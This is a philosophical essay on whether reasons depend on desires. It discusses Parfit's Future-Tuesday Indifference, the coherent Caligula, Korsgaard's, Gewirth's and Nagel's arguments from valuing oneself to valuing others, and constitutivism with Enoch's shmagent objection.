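Michael Smith suggested that someone with Future-Tuesday Indifference draws an arbitrary distinction, which makes his desires less coherent and unified than they could be. If so, a desire-based theorist who requires coherence can criticise him after all. Parfit replied that we can call the distinction arbitrary only if we assume that a pain's being milder is a reason to mind it less and its falling on a Tuesday is not. This assumption is about reasons that come from the things we want or fear, and Parfit thought desire-based theorists could not accept such reasons. A similar difficulty arose over Herb's shares, where the consistency of his preferences did not settle which differences ought to matter to him.

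### Counting the later desire

Sobel's own reply is that the person will want the agony to stop when it comes, and will then have a reason to be rid of it. Sobel holds that future reasons give us reasons now, so the person already has a reason to avoid the agony. Sobel denies that this principle brings in any view about what is worth wanting, because it does not specify what people should care about and applies only if they will care about something. It does restrict what people may end up wanting after deliberation, but so does the requirement that preferences be transitive, which desire-based theorists have always accepted. If Parfit insists that the theory is no longer subjectivist, Sobel recommends giving up the label and keeping the theory.

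In *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or the Guise of Caring*, Shemmer objects that Sobel's defence of the principle is circular. Sobel says that following it serves a person's concerns, but this assumes that future concerns already count. Adding that the future concerns belong to the same person does not help. My birthday in ten years is also mine, but that gives me no reason to celebrate it today. Similarly, if a scholar knows she will one day lose all her intellectual interests and want only to be rich, it is not obvious that she must start saving now. Shemmer adds that arguing against Sobel by assuming that only present concerns count would be just as circular.

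Sobel's principle handles some versions of the Tuesday man better than others. The divided man will desperately want the pain to stop on Tuesday, so he has a reason on Monday to choose Wednesday. Indy will never want Tuesday's pain to stop, so the principle gives him no reason to avoid it, which seems right because he will not suffer. The case of Chappell's man is less straightforward. If he knows what day it is and does not want the pain to stop, he will have a reason to avoid it only if disliking a sensation is itself a kind of desire.

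### Whether pain involves a desire

A desire-based theorist might say that nobody could be indifferent to agony, because a sensation that someone did not mind would not be agony. Parfit agrees that a sensation is painful only if we dislike it, and he thinks we have no reason to like or dislike any sensation. But the dislike comes with the sensation, so someone can be indifferent today to a pain that they will hate next week. The reply therefore fails unless future attitudes count.

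Parfit also denies that disliking a sensation is a desire. He argues that we can dislike only a sensation we are having now, whereas we can want things to happen in the future. He adds that we can fulfil a desire, but it makes no sense to talk of fulfilling a dislike. Sobel responds that these contrasts show only that disliking a sensation differs from wanting not to be in a state one dislikes. The dislike could still be another kind of desire, just as two very different animals can both be mammals.

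Parfit thinks that agony gives us reasons, and that a sensation counts as agony only because of a reaction we have no reason to have. So he accepts that some of our reasons depend on attitudes we just happen to have, while desire-based theorists hold that all of them do. Sobel concludes that even if the agony argument refutes theories that count only present desires, it does not refute the broader view that our reasons ultimately come from what we happen to favour or dislike. He had already argued in *Pain for Objectivists* (2005) that Parfit's and Scanlon's appeals to pleasure and pain did not provide a plausible alternative to the desire-based account of matters of taste.

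This is a strong point against Parfit, but his objection still applies to the theories he was mainly attacking, such as Williams's, which count as reasons only what could motivate the person now.

### Accepting the conclusion

Street and some other desire-based theorists accept that someone indifferent to their own future agony may have no reason to avoid it. *Practical Reason Not as Such* (Walden 2018) summarizes Street's position as the view that if you don't care about pain on Tuesdays or the suffering of others, and can coherently go on not caring, nobody has grounds for saying you have a reason to avoid that pain or relieve that suffering.

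Such theorists can add that almost everyone cares about their future agony, so their view hardly ever has this result in practice. That makes the view easier to accept but no more plausible about the exceptions. If someone faced a week of agony and could prevent it by pressing a button, most people would find it absurd to say that nothing counts in favour of pressing it, whatever the person felt about the agony.

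In *Subjective Prohibitions* (2010), Chappell finds the agony argument fairly persuasive but thinks it tries to do too much. Its first premise also contradicts nihilists, who believe that nobody has any reasons at all. He recommends disputing the reasons that desire-based theorists say people *do* have. His example is Bob, who wonders whether to torture a puppy. If Bob's strongest desires favour it, a simple desire-based theory implies that he has most reason to do it. One can reject that implication without first agreeing on any reason that everyone shares.

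### The ideally coherent Caligula

The best-known example of this kind is the ideally coherent Caligula in Gibbard's (1999) *Morality as consistency in living*, a discussion of Korsgaard's lectures. This Caligula, named after the Roman emperor notorious for his cruelty, aims at the suffering of others. He knows all the relevant facts, takes the most effective means to his end, and has no other aims that conflict with it.

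Nobody can exploit a torturer by offering him a series of trades if he always ranks outcomes by how much other people suffer, preferring more suffering to less. On a desire-based theory, he has no reason to stop torturing people and conclusive reason to continue. Street accepts that such a person is possible.

Most people are more horrified by Caligula than by the man who ignores Tuesdays, but they are less sure that Caligula is irrational. This may be partly because we can already call him cruel, and calling him unreasonable as well seems to add little. The Tuesday man harms only himself, so if we want to criticise him at all, "irrational" is the obvious word. Cruelty is also more familiar. We know what it would be like to want someone to suffer, if only from moments of anger, but it is hard to imagine not caring about future pain because it will come on a Tuesday.

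A more important difference is that the Tuesday man ignores something he otherwise cares about. He minds pain on the other six days of the week but can't say why Tuesday is different. Caligula makes no exceptions we could ask him to explain. Parfit draws a similar contrast with a man who gives generously to people in need within a mile of his home but ignores those a little further away. Parfit calls this man's concern irrational, but says that having no concern for others at all, "though deplorable, may not be irrational".

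We can test this explanation by giving Caligula a similar quirk. Suppose he wants everyone within a mile of his palace to suffer and does not care what happens to anyone else. He is less dangerous than before, but he seems more irrational. So our sense that someone is irrational appears to depend on how arbitrary their concerns are, not on how bad they are.

Parfit also holds that it is irrational to want something that is in no respect worth wanting, and even more irrational to want something worth avoiding. This principle could apply to Caligula, who wants other people's agony for its own sake. But he is irrational by this principle only if he, and not just his victims, has reason to avoid their agony. A Humean will deny that he has this reason, and it is much less obvious than his reason to avoid his own agony.

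Julia Markovits has tried to show that Caligula's immorality would make him incoherent, which would mean that the coherent Caligula Gibbard described is impossible. In *Is Subjectivism Incoherent?*, Sobel (2016) disputes her argument. Nothing in the description of Caligula's aims looks inconsistent, so anyone who thinks they hide an inconsistency needs to say where it is.

### What an intuition can prove

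If a theory implies that a plainly irrational person is rational, that is evidence against the theory. But the intuition has to be about the person described, and readers can easily picture the Tuesday man as someone who will bitterly regret his choice or who has not grasped how much the operation will hurt. He would then have gone wrong in ways that a Humean can often explain. Chappell's version removes these distractions, and the man still seems irrational to many people. That is some evidence that coherence is not enough for rationality, though it carries little weight with someone who considers the same case and does not share the reaction.

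As with the smoker, agreeing on whether to call the man "irrational" would not settle whether he has a reason to choose differently. A Humean and Parfit would still disagree about whether avoiding the extra 99 units of pain is a reason to choose Wednesday.

One can accept the first premise of the agony argument, that we all have a reason to want to avoid agony that does not depend on our present desires, without rejecting desire-based theories. Sobel accepts it and still thinks that all reasons come from desires and similar attitudes. He objects that Parfit merely stipulates that desire-based theories can count only present desires. Street agrees that only present desires count, so the stipulation does not weaken the argument against her. The argument then depends on the first premise, which Parfit supports mainly by asking "Who could possibly deny" that agony gives us reasons to want to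 avoid it. Street denies it, and Parfit has no further argument that she must accept.

Humeans can assume their conclusion too. A Humean who argues that the Tuesday man is rational because his preferences are consistent relies on the premise that only inconsistent preferences are irrational, which the example was meant to test. Street's defence is better because she tries to explain why our reaction to the man might be mistaken. Her explanation works well for Indy but much less well for Chappell's man.

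Parfit therefore seems to be right that it is irrational to be indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. But the principle that best explains this verdict is only that a person who minds pain should not ignore some of it for an arbitrary reason. It requires someone to care about more pain of a given kind only if they already care about some pain of that kind. Caligula does not care about other people's pain at all, so he can follow the principle fully and still torture them.

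## Whether valuing one's own ends commits one to valuing other people

Caligula cares about his own aims but not about anyone else's pain. Several philosophers have argued that anyone who values their own ends must, to be consistent, value other people too. Sidgwick and Parfit asked the egoist why it should matter whose pain it is, and he could reply that it simply does matter to him. Kant, Alan Gewirth and Thomas Nagel start instead from something the egoist already accepts about himself, and argue that it commits him to valuing other people. If any of them is right, Caligula's aims are inconsistent after all.

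### Kant's argument from humanity

By "humanity" Kant means the capacity to choose one's ends by reasoning. He says in the *Groundwork* that we must always treat humanity, in ourselves and in others, as an end and never merely as a means. His argument for this is very short. Korsgaard (2021), in *Valuing Our Humanity*, summarises a reconstruction of it that she first published in 1986. Suppose a woman decides to learn the cello:

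1. Because she is rational, she cannot decide to pursue an end unless she takes it to be good.
2. Learning the cello is not good in itself. It is good because it matters to her and she has chosen it.
3. So she takes herself to have the power to make ends good by choosing them.
4. So she must value herself as someone with this power, which means valuing her own humanity.
5. Other people have the same power.
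6. So she must value their humanity too.

The argument depends most on step 4, because that step moves from the value of what the woman chooses to the value of the woman herself. One could also reject an earlier step. Wallace's lecturer, who goes to the beach without thinking that she has any reason to, seems to be a counterexample to step 1. Parfit would reject step 2, because he thinks that if the cello is worth learning, it is because of what playing it is like, not because anyone chose it. *The Value of Humanity*, an essay on the argument, says that the argument relies heavily on Korsgaard's separate case against realism. The argument may not be Kant's, either. Timmermann (2006), in *Value without regress*, thinks that Kant was only surveying candidates for an end that everyone must have, and that he did not believe people are special because they confer value on what they choose.

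The best-known objection to step 4 comes from Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*. She denies that whatever makes things good must itself be good. Erkan (2025), in *A Reconstruction of Korsgaard on Autonomy’s Objective Value*, quotes some of her comparisons: people who paint things blue need not be blue, and chicken manure can produce good roses. Similarly, the woman's choice may make learning the cello worthwhile without showing that she has any special value.

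Langton also discusses Maria von Herbert, a student of Kant's philosophy who wrote to him in 1791. She said that nothing attracted her any more and that she felt superfluous, yet she found the demands of morality too easy. If people have value because they value things, it is hard to see what value Maria has. Her case also shows that a person can be moral without valuing her own ends, but this does not refute Korsgaard, whose argument is about people who do value theirs.

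Korsgaard now answers the objection to step 4 by saying that we value people *by* treating what matters to them as worth pursuing, instead of relying on the general principle that the source of all value must be valuable. A father who learns about beetles because his daughter loves them shows that he values her. Similarly, if the woman treats learning the cello as worthwhile only because it matters to her, she shows that she values herself.

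This is a good answer to Langton, but it makes the move from oneself to others harder. If valuing people means taking up their interests, we can value some people and not others. The father is not being inconsistent when he doesn't study whatever interests every other child in the street. Korsgaard herself reports that readers have asked why someone cannot value only their own humanity. Erkan quotes a similar objection from the Kant scholar Paul Guyer. Guyer says that even if our choices confer value, this does not explain why anyone should respect what other people value, unless we assume that a rational agent is already a moral one.

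Erkan concedes that a source of value need not be valuable, and tries to reach Korsgaard's conclusion another way. To act autonomously, a person must treat the same considerations as reasons whenever similar circumstances arise. In doing so, she gives a certain authority to the abilities she uses to govern her life. Everyone else has these abilities too, so Erkan thinks her respect for her own authority is consistent with recognising theirs. People who live together can then come to share values by recognising one another's authority. This is a plausible account of how values come to be shared, but the egoist can agree that he could consistently respect other people's authority over their lives and still deny that he has to.

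### The Mafioso

Korsgaard (1992), in *The Sources of Normativity*, gives another version of the argument, which starts from how people think of themselves. She uses the term "practical identity" for a description under which people value themselves and find their lives worth living, such as being a parent, a psychiatrist or a Christian. Such identities give people reasons, and people have obligations not to do what their identities forbid. For example, a psychiatrist might say that she couldn't live with herself if she betrayed a patient's confidence.

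Nothing moral follows yet, because, Korsgaard says, someone could think of himself as the steward of his own interests and so be an egoist. But she argues that you can ask of any identity why you should live up to it. Part of the answer is that you need some identity, because human beings reflect on what they do and cannot act without reasons. Since this need comes from being human, you must also value your humanity if you let any of your identities guide you. Korsgaard concludes that "Enlightenment morality is true."

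The philosopher G. A. Cohen replied, in the 1996 edition of the lectures, with the example of an idealised Mafioso, who does not believe in relieving suffering or in keeping promises to just anyone, but lives by a code of strength and honour. When the code requires something hideous and he is tempted to run away, he steels himself, because he could not go on being who he is if he ran. He seems to bind himself just as Korsgaard describes, but he may be binding himself to commit murder.

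Korsgaard accepted that the Mafioso really is obligated to follow his code. But she argued that if he kept asking why being strong and honourable matters, he would find that it matters only because his humanity does. This would commit him to valuing humanity in general, and so to leaving the Mafia.

The Mafioso could agree with much of this. Perhaps he does need some code to live by, and perhaps this is partly why his own code matters to him. But a meal matters to a hungry man partly because people need food, and it does not follow that he must care whether anyone else eats. Korsgaard's better example is someone who argues that our lives are meaningless without ties to a particular community. As she points out, this person is pleading on behalf of all human beings, not just his own community. But he was already concerned about everyone when he made the plea, whereas the Mafioso makes no such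 plea.

In *A Law of One's Own*, O'Shea makes the related argument that Korsgaard cannot adequately justify the standards people are supposed to use to criticise their own identities. Without such standards, the laws that people give themselves are arbitrary. The Mafioso may be able to revise his code by asking what a man of honour would do, but asking this will not lead him to leave the Mafia.

Even if Korsgaard is right about the Mafioso, her argument does not establish impartiality. She says in a note that our more fundamental identities need not always override the others. Someone could therefore value humanity in everyone and still put his family first.

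### From needing freedom to having a right to it

Gewirth's argument, in *Reason and Morality* (1978), does not depend on where value comes from. He asks what people must think about the things they need in order to act at all:

1. An agent acts for purposes that she regards as good.
2. She cannot achieve her purposes without freedom and well-being, which includes such things as life and health.
3. So she must regard her freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
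4. So she must hold that she has a right to them, which implies that other people ought not to take them away.
5. She must hold that she has this right simply because she is an agent with purposes.
6. So she must accept that every agent has the same right.

Whether the argument succeeds depends on step 4, since the steps after it are fairly secure. She might try to avoid the conclusion by saying she has the right because she is unusually clever. Gewirth replies that she would then have to admit that if she were less clever, she would have no right to freedom despite needing it just as much.

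But needing something is different from having a right to it. Suppose two castaways have only enough water for one. Each needs it to survive, and so to achieve anything else. Each will try to get it, but neither has to think the other ought to let him have it.

Gewirth argues that a castaway who denied having such a right would contradict himself. If he has no right to the water, then the other man may take it, and he cannot accept that while also thinking "I must have it." But these two thoughts do not conflict, because the first is about what the other man is permitted to do and the second is about what the castaway needs and is determined to get. The castaway can simply guard the water. As Bernard Williams added in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), someone who wants to be left alone does not have to lay down any rules about it.

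Gewirth says the right in step 4 is at first only prudential, because the agent claims it based on her own needs. This makes the step easier to accept, but less follows from it. If a prudential right only gives the agent grounds for demanding freedom, then every agent has such grounds, but nobody yet has a reason to do what the others demand. If it also gives other people a reason to leave her alone, then her needs give reasons to people who do not care about her. An egoist would not grant that, so this version of the argument assumes what it is supposed to prove.

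### Nagel on being one person among others

Nagel's *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) starts with prudence. If you know that you will be in Rome in six weeks and will have reason to speak Italian there, you have a reason to start learning it now. Nagel thinks that someone who denied this would be failing to see the present as one time among others that are equally real. He argues that people who see reasons only in their own interests make a parallel mistake about themselves. In outline:

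1. A person can think about her pain from her own point of view ("I am in pain") or impersonally ("that person is in pain").
2. When she judges from her own point of view that she has a reason to end the pain, she accepts a justification for wanting it to end.
3. If she sees herself as just one person among others, she must be able to make the same judgement impersonally and accept the same justification.
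4. If a person's pain gave a reason only to that person, the impersonal judgement would not justify anyone else in wanting it to end.
5. So anyone's pain gives everyone a reason to want it to end.

The crucial premise here is step 3. Nagel thinks that people who reject it are in effect practical solipsists, who treat themselves as the only real person when they decide what to do, even if they know that other people are real too.

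An egoist can reply that he knows other people are real. From the impersonal point of view, he judges that everyone, including a certain man who happens to be him, has a reason to end their own pain. This judgement moves him to act once he adds "and I am that man." Similarly, an announcement that passengers for Leeds should go to platform four means the same to everybody in the station, but only those going to Leeds have a reason to move. A traveller going to York can stay where she is and still recognise that the other passengers are real.

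Nagel might answer that being *me* is not a feature that could justify special treatment. But this assumes that justification has to be impersonal, which the egoist denies. Nagel later gave up the view that all reasons are impersonal, accepting in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that some depend on our own projects and relationships.

### What consistency requires

The three arguments run into the same difficulty. Philosophers call a reason agent-neutral if it is a reason for everyone, and agent-relative if it is a reason only for someone who stands in a certain relation to it. Suppose two people apply for a job that each badly needs. Each can see that the other has just as good a reason to want it. But these reasons are agent-relative, so neither has to conclude that she has a reason to help the other.

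| Argument | What consistency requires an egoist to grant | What the argument needs |
|---|---|---|
| Kant | Your humanity is a source of reasons for you | Your humanity is a source of reasons for him |
| Gewirth | You have the same grounds as he has for demanding freedom | He has a reason to do what you demand |
| Nagel | You have a reason to end your pain | He has a reason to end your pain |

Korsgaard accepts this objection. She says that consistency can force her to admit that your desires are reasons for you, but not to share them. She also thinks that arguments from consistency would work in the wrong way even if they succeeded, because they would show that she has an obligation to *herself*, not to you, to treat you well.

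Samuel (2023), in *Toward a Post-Kantian Constructivism*, illustrates the difference between breaking a commitment to oneself and wronging another person with the example of someone who promises himself that he will smile more at strangers. If he is too grouchy to smile at a woman who walks past, he breaks his promise but does not wrong her, whereas he would wrong her if he trod on her foot. An argument that starts from what a person is committed to by valuing himself may explain only the first kind of failure.

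### Korsgaard on public reasons

Korsgaard tries to remove the difficulty by denying that reasons are private, adapting an argument of Ludwig Wittgenstein's about language. Suppose you have a sensation you cannot describe to anyone, and decide to call it "S." If "S" just refers to whatever makes you feel like saying "S," you can never use the word wrongly. Wittgenstein concludes that "S" has no meaning, because to mean something by a word is to follow a rule that you could break.

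Korsgaard thinks that if something is a reason for you to act, you ought to act on it, and you might fail to. She compares this to the relation between a legislator who makes a law and a citizen who can disobey it. When you give yourself a reason, you are both legislator and citizen. But she thinks that if you can bind yourself in this way, it must also be possible for you and other people to bind each other.

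The comparison seems to establish less than this. As Korsgaard says, Wittgenstein's argument allows a personal language as long as other people could learn it. By analogy, a person's reasons would have to be *understandable* to other people. The job applicants understand each other's reasons, but that doesn't give either of them a reason to withdraw.

Korsgaard also appeals to everyday examples. If someone calls your name, you can keep walking, but you will be ignoring them, and you will probably feel you owe them an excuse. When a student comes to a teacher's office to arrange a meeting, the two of them seem to work out together when they should meet. If reasons were private, she says, each would have to deliberate alone and then announce a decision, again and again until their decisions happened to match, which is an odd description of an ordinary conversation.

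An egoist can say that it is a fact about our psychology that human beings are very susceptible to pressure from one another. Korsgaard replies with the case of a stranger who is tormenting you. You ask how he would like it if someone did that to him, and he realises that he would resent it and think the other person had an obligation to stop. If he can obligate others just by being *someone*, then so can you. Korsgaard admits that the argument would fail if he thought, "But then I am me, after all," but she says this never really happens, because he would have to hear your words as mere noise.

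Caligula is a counterexample to this last claim. When his victims beg him to stop, he understands them and may enjoy their pleas. He may also hate the idea of being tortured himself without thinking that his torturer would have any reason to stop. Korsgaard qualifies her position in a note, where she says that other people's demands are, strictly speaking, candidates for being reasons, as our own inclinations are. Caligula can accept this too, because he considers his victims' demands and rejects them, just as other people consider and reject a passing urge.

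### Agency as something social

Korsgaard later tried a different argument in *Self-Constitution* (2009). When people act together, as the teacher and student do if both turn up for their meeting, each has to treat the other's reasons as bearing on what to do. She thinks that even someone who never acted with other people would have to cooperate in this way with their own future self. And nobody can decide to cooperate *only* with themselves, because who a person is depends partly on what they go on to choose.

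Walden (2018), in *Morality, Agency, and Other People*, finds two mistakes in this argument. First, a person can decide to keep to himself even if it isn't settled exactly who he will be. If two neighbours on the prairie have just started to build their houses, one can say that he would rather work on just his own, even though there are no property lines yet and neither house has a definite shape. Second, even if there is no sharp limit to the people one must cooperate with, it does not follow that one must cooperate with everyone, just as the lack of an exact number of hairs that separates being bald from not being bald does not mean that everyone is bald.

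Walden thinks these arguments fail because they begin with an agent who could exist alone. He argues that nobody can act without being intelligible to others. To act, a person must have beliefs and intentions about particular things. For example, Walden thinks Nigel counts as intending to blow up Windsor Castle, and not Buckingham Palace, because a fully informed observer could make sense of him by attributing that intention to him. If no observer, however well informed, could make sense of someone's behaviour in this way, that person would have no intentions and would not be an agent.

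Walden adds that people who reflect on their actions must take account of what makes those actions possible. Some of these conditions are brute facts, such as the moon being too heavy to lift with a garden trowel. Others depend on institutions. For example, a batter who ignores the umpire isn't really playing baseball. Walden argues that interpretation is also a shared practice, in which other people have an authority somewhat like the umpire's, and that a reflective agent must therefore respect their authority to say whether what she does makes sense.

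Walden recognises that this is still a long way from morality. In his example, he robs a man called Felix at gunpoint, and Felix understands exactly what he is doing. Walden responds that Felix interprets people with his whole capacity for reasoning, and that Felix's judgements about what makes sense depend partly on his judgements about right and wrong. Walden concludes that we cannot coherently respect Felix as an interpreter while ignoring his objection to being robbed. But he leaves open how much weight the objection has, and allows that other reasons might defeat it.

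The comparison with the umpire is doubtful. An umpire's decision makes the batter out, whereas Felix's opinion does not determine what anyone intends. Walden allows for this by appealing to a fully informed interpreter, but then it is less clear why the actual Felix has any authority. Even if he does, authority over one question need not extend to others. A spy has to pay close attention to how other people will interpret her, and she may accept that they are good judges of what makes sense, while aiming to deceive them.

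Samuel goes further and holds that relations to other people are part of what it is to be an agent. This view comes from Johann Gottlieb Fichte and G. W. F. Hegel, two German philosophers who wrote after Kant. Korsgaard thinks that each person can step back from their desires and reflect on them without anyone else, and then recognise that others can do so too. On Samuel's view, people can step back only because they recognise others and know that those others recognise them in return. When two friends watch a sunset together, part of what each experiences is that they are watching it together. Samuel thinks that our awareness of one another as agents is shared in the same way.

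If this is right, no agent can regard everybody else as a mere object. But Samuel does not think we can deduce a morality from it. Just as the capacity for language develops into English in one place and Mandarin in another, mutual recognition develops into particular families, courts and other institutions, which determine what their members owe one another. The idea that everyone has a certain standing just as a *person* developed over a long history. Samuel thinks a society could coherently do without it and define people entirely by roles such as parent and child, or ruler and subject.

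The Mafioso fits this view well. He learned his code from other people, and he has honour only because other Mafiosi recognise it. So even if agents must recognise some other people, they need not recognise everyone. Samuel also admits that the view offers little comfort to people who find their society oppressive and want to criticise it from outside.

### Markovits's internalist argument

Julia Markovits argues differently for a Kantian conclusion in *Moral Reason* (2014). She is an internalist, so she thinks that people's reasons depend on the ends they have, or would have if they were procedurally rational. Unlike Williams, she does not require that a reason be able to motivate the person who has it. Although she ties reasons to people's ends, she argues that everyone has reasons to be moral, because anyone who values anything is rationally committed to valuing humanity.

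Markovits tries to supply an argument where Smith only predicted that fully rational people would converge. Roughly, she thinks a rational person should be able to say why her own ends are worth pursuing. For many ends, the person can ultimately say only that they matter to her, which justifies pursuing them only if *she* matters. But she will find nothing that makes her matter and other people not. To be consistent, she must value everyone capable of valuing things.

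Markovits's argument does not start by claiming that other people's interests give everyone reasons, so it avoids the most obvious way of assuming its conclusion. It depends most heavily on the claim that it is arbitrary to value one's own humanity and nobody else's. Unlike the man who ignores pain on future Tuesdays, who cannot say why Tuesdays are different, the egoist can say that his own ends are the ones he has. To call this a bad answer, Markovits needs a view about which differences between people matter. Parfit made the same point against Smith. It is awkward for an internalist, who cannot simply assert that the difference between oneself and others is irrelevant.

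Caligula could also reject the first step of Markovits's argument, that he must justify his ends and can do so only by supposing that he matters. He wants other people to suffer, but he may never have thought that their suffering is worth bringing about because *he* wants it. If someone asks him to justify his aim, he can say that he has no justification and does not need one. A Humean such as Hubin would agree.

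## Whether the norms of agency bind every agent

Constitutivism is the view that some norms bind every agent because following them, or aiming to, is part of being an agent. If moral norms are among them, they bind anyone who acts, whatever he values. Caligula can refuse to justify his aims, but he can hardly deny that he acts, and constitutivists think this may be enough to bind him.

Constitutivists hold that action has an aim or principle that is part of what acting is, and they often explain the idea with chess. Trying to checkmate the opponent is part of what playing chess is, so we can say that a beginner who leaves her queen undefended has made a mistake without first asking whether checkmate is worth achieving. A child who arranges the pieces in a pretty pattern, with no interest in checkmate, makes no such mistake because he is not playing chess.

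### Three accounts of what agency involves

In *Self-Constitution*, Korsgaard compares an agent to a house. A house with a leaking roof is a bad house, but a heap of bricks is not a house at all, because its parts do not fit together in a way that could give anyone shelter. She thinks a person's impulses need organising too. If the strongest impulse simply moved a woman's body, the movement would come from something in her and not from *her*. Pauer-Studer (2017), in *Korsgaard’s Constitutivism and the Possibility of Bad Action*, sets out how Korsgaard gets from here to Kant. In outline:

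1. To act, a person must choose, as a whole, which of her impulses to act on.
2. She cannot do this by treating an impulse as a reason on one occasion only, with no implications for any other.
3. So she must act on a universal principle.
4. To act on a universal principle is to follow the categorical imperative.
5. So following the categorical imperative is part of being an agent.

The fourth step is doubtful. Caligula acts on the principle of causing as much suffering as he can. Because he applies it on every occasion, it seems universal enough for the third step, but he need not will that anyone else act on it. Korsgaard partly recognized this problem in *The Sources of Normativity*, where she distinguished the categorical imperative from the moral law, which limits us to principles that every rational being could accept as part of one shared system of cooperation. She admitted that her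 argument established only the categorical imperative. To get from there to the moral law, she relied on her claim that reasons are public, which Caligula can reject.

The American philosopher David Velleman thinks that action aims at self-understanding. A woman who walks into the kitchen and cannot remember why will usually stop until she knows what she is doing. On Velleman's view, she stops because every agent has a drive to do things they can make sense of. This drive operates alongside her other desires, influencing which of them she acts on and how she fits them together.

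The aim of understanding oneself does not obviously require kindness. A lifelong swindler who lets an easy victim go may find his own behaviour baffling. Velleman accepts that people can understand themselves without living morally. He claims only that the aim tends to favour morality, partly because people who deal with one another also need to make sense to one another.

Smith (2013), in *A constitutivist theory of reasons*, has the more ambitious aim of showing that anyone who could respond rationally to their situation, and did so, would choose to be moral. In *The Moral Problem* he had only predicted that fully rational people would converge on the same desires. He now argues that any ideal agent must have two particular desires, whatever else she wants: to help people have rational capacities, and not to interfere when they exercise them.

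On Smith's view, agents are beings that can find out what the world is like and satisfy their desires, and an ideal agent does both perfectly and not by luck. But the two abilities can conflict. Suppose a woman badly wants to believe that her business is doing well. If this wish affects how she reads the accounts, she will satisfy a desire by making herself worse at learning the truth. An ideal agent would avoid this because she would want not to interfere with her own reasoning. She also depends on her later self to finish what she starts, so she would want to help that later self reason well too. Smith then argues that depending on other people is no different in principle, so an ideal agent would want to help everyone and interfere with no one. Since he still ties our reasons to what our ideal counterparts would want, he concludes that we all have reason to help others and not to interfere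 with them.

The part of this argument about the woman's own future requires little more than prudence. Extending the argument to other people is much harder, because she depends on her accountant but not on a stranger in another country, and she might do better if a competitor reasoned badly. Smith needs the premise that the difference between the woman and other people is irrelevant, and an egoist will reject that premise, as he does when Nagel or Markovits relies on it.

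In *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, Ferrero (2009) explains that any version of constitutivism must derive enough content from the nature of agency to resemble morality, and must show that this content has authority, so that an agent cannot ignore it the way a child can ignore the rules of chess. Doing both is hard because the more an account builds into agency, the more follows from being an agent, but the easier it becomes to imagine an intelligent being who isn't an agent.

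### The shmagent

The philosopher David Enoch published the best-known objection about authority in 2006. Suppose the building where you are playing chess is about to collapse. Advancing your rook may be the correct move in the game, but you ought to run. You have a reason to follow the rules of chess only if you have a reason to play, and the rules don't supply that reason. Enoch thinks the same is true of agency. Even if all agents aim at unity or self-understanding, this matters only to someone who has a reason to be an agent.

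Enoch imagines a "shmagent", who is very like an agent but lacks the aim that makes someone an agent. In his example, Korsgaard tells the shmagent that he is not really acting unless he aims to unify himself. The shmagent replies that she can classify his movements however she likes, and asks, "But why should I be an agent?" If he needs a reason to be an agent, it has to come from somewhere other than agency, so constitutivism has not explained where the authority of norms comes from.

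Ferrero answers that agency differs from a game like chess because asking whether to take part in it already requires taking part. Playing chess, giving it up and wondering whether to take it up again are all things that agents do. Someone who asks whether to go on being an agent is weighing reasons, which is also an exercise of agency. So if the shmagent understands his question and wants an answer, he is already an agent. If he only says the words without understanding them, he is not criticizing constitutivism.

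Ferrero accepts that people can stop being agents. Someone who takes a sleeping pill before a long flight suspends her agency for a few hours. But she takes the pill for a reason, so she is not indifferent to the standards of agency in the way the shmagent claims to be.

Enoch anticipated an answer like Ferrero's and suggested that even if the shmagent cannot leave the game, he can still play it "half-heartedly, indeed under protest". Ferrero replies that agency differs from chess in this respect. A hostage whose captor forces him to play chess might make only legal moves, but he is only pretending to play, because he is trying to stay alive, not to win. Nobody can merely pretend to act in the same way, because pretending is itself acting.

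That is a good answer to someone who claims to be pretending, but Enoch's protester may be acting in earnest. He might accept that he cannot help aiming at self-understanding and still wonder why he should care whether he achieves it.

### Replies that do not rely on inescapability

Silverstein (2015), in *The Shmagency Question*, also defends constitutivism but denies that agency is inescapable in any interesting sense. He compares agency to his office, which is not a prison just because he has to do something in it, such as stand up, in order to leave. Similarly, people are not trapped in agency just because they have to act in order to deliberately stop being agents.

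Silverstein distinguishes two questions that the shmagent might be asking. One is whether an agent has reason to remain an agent. We ask a version of this ordinary question whenever we choose between a local and a general anaesthetic. The aim of agency may even give an agent reason to stop being one. Suppose that all action aimed at pleasure. People who pursue pleasure too deliberately often get less of it, so this aim might sometimes give them reason to stop pursuing it, perhaps by taking a nap. Silverstein sees no threat to constitutivism here, because an agent who stops for this reason is still following the aim.

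The other question is whether someone who is not an agent has a reason to become one. Silverstein thinks this question makes no sense, because only beings that can reason about what to do can have reasons to act. A sleeping man cannot wake up for a reason, so it would be odd to insist that he has a reason to. On Korsgaard's and Velleman's accounts of agency, squirrels do nothing for reasons, so there is no point in asking what reasons they have.

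One can accept this without becoming a constitutivist. Parfit could agree that squirrels have no reasons and still hold that people's reasons come from facts about what is worth achieving. Similarly, only people who can read can follow a written recipe, but being able to read does not determine what is in the recipe. Silverstein suggests that constitutivists close this gap by claiming that being suitably related to the aim of agency is just *what it is* for something to be a reason for action. If that is true, the shmagency objection fails. But Parfit would deny this claim, and anyone who accepts it has already accepted constitutivism.

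Hille Paakkunainen thinks that constitutivists do not need to show that anyone has a reason to be an agent. In her view, the nature of agency might explain all the reasons that agents have, even if there is no further reason to be an agent. She compares this with explaining why a ball is round by describing how its particles are arranged, which does not require the particles themselves to be round. Similarly, an explanation of reasons can start from something that is not a reason.

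This removes the demand for a reason to be an agent, which no constitutivist could meet. If that reason came from agency, it would need the same explanation as every other reason, and if it came from elsewhere, constitutivism would not explain every reason. But Paakkunainen recognises that constitutivists still have to explain how the aim of agency produces reasons when the aim of chess does not.

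### Enoch's rejoinder

In 2011 Enoch replied to the appeal to inescapability. He was willing to grant that we cannot help being agents, but he denied that this shows what we ought to do. He thinks inferring "you should do this" from "you inescapably do this" is "not even the tiniest little bit" better than inferring it from "you do this". For example, if a man cannot climb a staircase without counting the steps, his compulsion gives him no reason to count them correctly.

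Enoch also said that the shmagent need not be a possible person. A philosopher who publishes a paper arguing that nobody should write philosophy papers is inconsistent, but her argument may still be sound, and if it is, other philosophers should stop writing papers. Similarly, it may be self-defeating for a shmagent to ask why anyone should be an agent, but we can still wonder whether the question has an answer.

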